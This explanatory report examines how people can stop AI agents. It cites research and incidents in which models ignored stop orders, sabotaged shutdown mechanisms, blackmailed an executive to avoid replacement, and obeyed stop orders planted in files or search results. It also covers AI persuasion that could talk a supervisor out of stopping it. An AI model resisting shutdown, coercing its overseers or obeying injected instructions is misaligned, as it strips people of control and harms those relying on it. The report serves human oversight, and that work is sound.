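"Entire" is probably an exaggeration, because the command in the screenshot would have spared recent messages and those on the list.

Yue had noticed the problem by her 6:00 message. When she typed her last order more than two minutes later, the assistant was still working. At four deletions a second, it would delete 720 emails in three minutes. Her orders reached the chat but had no effect, so a stop that worked would have helped her more than noticing sooner. She also began with a question, which delayed her first order. That is a natural reaction, but it is safer to stop the assistant first and ask afterwards.

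PC Gamer cites an X user who told Yue that sending only the word "stop" would have aborted the job. All her orders had contained other words. The magazine's reporter found it strange that she had not tried "stop" alone, and raised the possibility that the incident never happened. Yue said she had made a "rookie mistake" because weeks of success had made her overconfident. If the X user was right, the design is still poor, because a frightened person can't be expected to remember the exact wording of an emergency stop.

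Afterwards the assistant apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. If the software stores that promise only in the conversation, the next compaction could remove it, as the last one removed her instruction.

### Whether a model obeys an order to stop

Yue's orders failed in one product on one evening. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models ignore such orders by inserting an order to stop into recorded coding sessions and recording what the model did next. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six different orders at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator.

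On the three collections of tasks, the models failed to stop in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of trials. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of trials on each collection, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The leading commercial models obeyed more often than the open-weight ones, so this test provides no evidence that more capable models are more likely to disobey, though seven models are too few to be sure.

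The researchers also ran the command-line tasks without the signature, so nothing showed who had sent the order to stop. In a separate test, they planted an order to stop in files and search results that the model read as it worked. The model failed this test if it obeyed, because anybody could have written the order.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted order |
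|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models had no way to check who sent a stop order, the ones their owners could stop most easily were mostly the ones a stranger could stop too. A false stop order can waste time or cause more serious harm. Perez describes an assistant that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

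The trials closest to Ruth's situation used real developers' conversations, in which the order arrived as the user's next message. A plain request to stop now failed in 2.7% of those trials, and in 18.2% of Qwen's. In 61% of all failures in these conversations, the model had already checked the signature and found it genuine.

Some models explained that they had nearly finished, or that the task came first. When an order to stop mentioned that the computing budget was almost used up, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry. In the trials without a signature, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time. Ruth therefore can't wait for a refusal before trying something else. If the assistant takes one more action after her order, she should treat the order as having failed.

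Models also struggle with milder interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that even powerful models had difficulty when a user revised a request partway through a long task on a website.

The percentages from *ShutdownMod* apply to coding, and the researchers blocked the models' commands, so nobody had to end a real process. Biyani and colleagues add that they tested only whether a model obeys an order it receives. A model that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score.

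Stronger instructions do not reliably stop a model from resisting shutdown. Perez recounts an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. Most of the models resisted more often when the command to allow shutdown was in their permanent instructions than when it was in the user's message.

### Stops that do not pass through the assistant

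The model acts only through ordinary software, so Perez concludes that people should stop it there, for example by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. This works whatever the model produces. Yue did this when she killed the processes. Hers was an independent stop, one that does not depend on the assistant or anything it controls.

Each independent stop has gaps:

| Stop | What it halts | What it misses |
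|---|---|---|
| Ending the program at the computer | Whatever that program is doing on that machine | Jobs it has started elsewhere or scheduled for later |
| Cutting the computer's internet connection | Sending, paying and anything else that needs a connection | A deletion already running on the computer, and any part of the assistant on other servers |
| Revoking access from another device | Further use of that mailbox, folder or account | Other services, copies it has already made, and mail rules it has set up |
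| Asking a bank to freeze an account | Payments, even if Ruth has lost her own login | Whatever happens while she waits on the phone |
| Letting credentials expire | All use of them, without any action by Ruth | Everything it does before they expire |

The first two usually require someone to be near the machine, so they don't help Ruth on the train. Her best way to stop the assistant from there is to revoke its access, using a device and an account it can't get into. Changing a password may not be enough, because some services leave existing sessions open. She should also remove the assistant from the list of connected programs and sign out every device.

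The order in which she revokes the assistant's access affects how much harm it can do. Suppose it can use five services and she needs a minute to cut off each one. Through her bank it could do £200 of harm a minute, and through each of the others £10. If she cuts off the bank first, the harm comes to 200 × 1 + 10 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = £340. If she cuts it off last, the harm is 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 200 × 5 = £1,100. She won't work this out in an emergency, so she should write the list on paper beforehand. By trying the procedure once during a harmless job, she could also learn how long an order to stop takes to reach the assistant and whether it has any effect.

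Stopping the assistant can itself do damage. Perez notes that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent. For Ruth, the equivalent is a job left half-finished, such as a batch of invoices in which only some clients have received the corrected version. She has to check the state of the work before anyone continues it.

Perez also examined how often people stop harmful AI systems. Two language models from different companies classified reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Among incidents where a stop would have been possible, those involving physical harm or autonomous systems mostly lacked the technical means for one. The 80% figure probably overstates how rare stopping is, because a system stopped before it does harm seldom gets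 into such a database.

### Actions that can be undone

Stopping an action late does less harm if Ruth can reverse it. Yue's assistant was moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover most of them.

Sending an email is harder to reverse, but delaying its delivery can leave time to cancel it. Suppose Ruth's mail provider holds each of the assistant's messages for ten minutes before sending it. If she stops the assistant within 45 seconds of the first bad message, she can cancel all the bad messages. If she stops it an hour after the first one, she can cancel only those from the last ten minutes.

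An undo therefore helps only if she notices in time and the assistant can't remove it. A trash folder that the assistant can empty protects her from its mistakes but not from an assistant that works against her.

### How well AI systems persuade

Everything so far assumes that Ruth wants to stop the assistant, but it writes to her all day and could try to talk her out of it. Demir, the student who discovered Mythos 5's malicious code, began to doubt a correct conclusion when two accounts run by the model contradicted him.

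In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of AI and expert human persuaders covered here, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The experts had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

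| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The figures for movement are measured relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

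In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Messages with more factual claims were also more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate.

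Ruth could apply the same constraint. Software outside the assistant could cut its justification for any action to fifty words and wait ninety seconds before showing another. But the constrained AI was still as persuasive as the best human group in the study, so a short message may be enough to mislead her.

### How far this resembles a decision to stop

The experiments differ from Ruth's situation in ways that could make their results overstate or understate an assistant's influence on her. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, but an assistant normally has no such instruction. Most participants had little at stake in a discussion of public policy, and £1 is a small donation. Ruth would be deciding about her own clients, whom she knows well. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so knowledge protects people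 only a little.

An average shift of several points also does not measure how many decisions would change. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. This figure is more relevant because it resembles the case of a supervisor who is inclined to refuse and ends up approving. However, some people's answers would have changed anyway, and changing your mind about a policy is easier than ignoring emails disappearing from your own inbox.

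In other respects, a stop decision is easier to influence. The assistant only has to keep Ruth reading, without convincing her that an action is good. Three minutes of plausible answers add three minutes to the part of the delay she spends deciding. She also has a long and mostly helpful history with her assistant, while the participants had no history with their persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to persuaders people already know and trust.

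In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for public debate, but it does not help Ruth much, because she has to be right within the minute. The follow-up does not show whether waiting an hour, or overnight, would let her recover her own judgement.

### Private information as leverage

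An assistant that reads the supervisor's mail could also threaten her. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave models access to the mail of a simulated company. The models learned that an executive was about to replace them, and also learned something private about him. Perez reports how often they resorted to blackmail:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
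|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. The researchers called that version "extremely contrived".

One objection is that the set-up was artificial, because the researchers showed the model a threat and a means of averting it at the same time, which rarely happens in an ordinary mailbox. Perez agrees that such dilemmas are stylised, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in real use. He cites a later benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misaligned behaviour, at 15.8%, compared with 26.0% for avoiding effort.

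This objection makes the percentages less reliable, but models from several companies still showed that they could find the leverage and use it. Those models are also more than a year old. The newer models in *ShutdownMod* mostly stopped when told to, but nobody had threatened to replace them or given them a secret to use, so that result can't show whether they would still resort to blackmail.

Ruth's assistant has had access to years of her mail, including messages about her tax, her health and her clients, which it could use to threaten her. She can reduce this leverage by giving it access only to recent mail, or to a separate address for invoices. If it did threaten her, she would no longer doubt whether to stop it. The threat would work only if she believed that nobody else could stop the assistant and that it could still carry out the threat after she had acted. She would be less likely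 to believe either if a second person could also revoke its access.

### What the supervisor stands to lose

A supervisor can also talk herself out of stopping the assistant because she wants the work done. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote that he "felt withdrawal" when the computer running his assistant went offline for six hours. A supervisor who is that attached to an assistant will be slow to switch it off over a suspicion.

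Suppose stopping a job costs Ruth £100 in lost time, and letting it continue could do £5,000 of harm. Counting everyone's losses, she should stop when the chance of harm exceeds 100/5,000, or 2%. But if four-fifths of the harm would fall on her clients, she would bear only £1,000 of it, so her own expected loss exceeds £100 only when the chance is above 10%. Between 2% and 10%, she is better off continuing, although stopping would be better overall.

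Her stake also makes her easier to persuade. She stops if she puts the chance of harm at 12%, but an argument that lowers her estimate to 8% persuades her to continue, even though 8% is four times the level at which she ought to stop. The argument that the job is nearly finished is especially tempting, because she would get the benefit of the whole job by accepting a few more minutes of risk. Some models in *ShutdownMod* gave the same reason for not stopping.

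### Stopping rules fixed in advance

Ruth can make the decision before there is anything to argue about. She could write down that she will revoke the assistant's access if it

- contacts anyone who is not on her client list;
- deletes or moves more than 20 items in an hour without her approval;
- continues after an order to stop;
- argues against being stopped, or mentions something private while doing so.

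Under the rule, she stops the assistant first and asks for explanations afterward, so she spends almost no time deciding. The assistant's arguments, however good, are also irrelevant, because they don't change whether it has deleted 21 items. Software can enforce the second rule even if no one notices the deletions, which would limit the loss to 20 emails instead of 180.

Rules of this kind cause false stops. The first rule, for example, will interrupt a good job when a client changes his address. The rules also miss whatever Ruth did not foresee, including harm that builds up through small steps that each look sensible. An automatic monitor may help with these. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. A warning that early could give Ruth time to stop the assistant before it did any harm.

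The rule's main weakness is that she can waive it. She wrote it on a calm Sunday and has to apply it on a busy Thursday, when the assistant has one invoice left. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether committing to a decision beforehand makes people harder to persuade, so the case for such rules rests more on reasoning than on evidence. The rules are likely to be strongest when software applies them or someone else knows about them.

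### A second person, and one with nothing to gain

If Ruth and her accountant can each stop the assistant, it has to persuade both of them to let it continue. Suppose it would succeed with each of them 48% of the time, the figure for people who changed sides on a policy. If their judgements are independent, it would persuade both 23% of the time. But their judgements aren't independent if the assistant convinces Ruth first and she then explains the problem to the accountant, because he hears the assistant's case from someone he trusts. The accountant should look at the bank statement or the mail archive before he hears her opinion.

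Two people may each leave it to the other to stop the assistant, just as they may each leave the watching to the other. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. The danger was visible, and they needed no permission or expertise to press the button. Ruth and her accountant should therefore agree that whoever sees a problem first stops the assistant without consulting the other. This raises the number of false stops. If each wrongly stops 5% of harmless jobs, about 10% will be interrupted.

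The accountant also gains nothing from the reminders going out, so he has no reason to tolerate a 9% chance of harm for the sake of an afternoon's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation of roles. But if he would share the blame for any harm and loses nothing when a job stops, his safest course is to stop everything. Ruth would then soon stop asking him, so she should involve him only in the few serious matters for which he already gets alerts.

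A person with no stake in the matter can still be persuaded. Most participants in the persuasion experiments gained nothing from changing their minds, but the AI still shifted their views. Even a disinterested supervisor should therefore avoid discussing the matter with the assistant and judge from records the assistant did not write.

Restarting is a separate decision, and it can be slower because nothing is getting worse in the meantime. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI governance. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified when a system may resume. A workable rule for Ruth would be that either person can stop the assistant alone but both must agree to restart it. Before they do, she should know what caused the problem or have removed the permission that made it possible.
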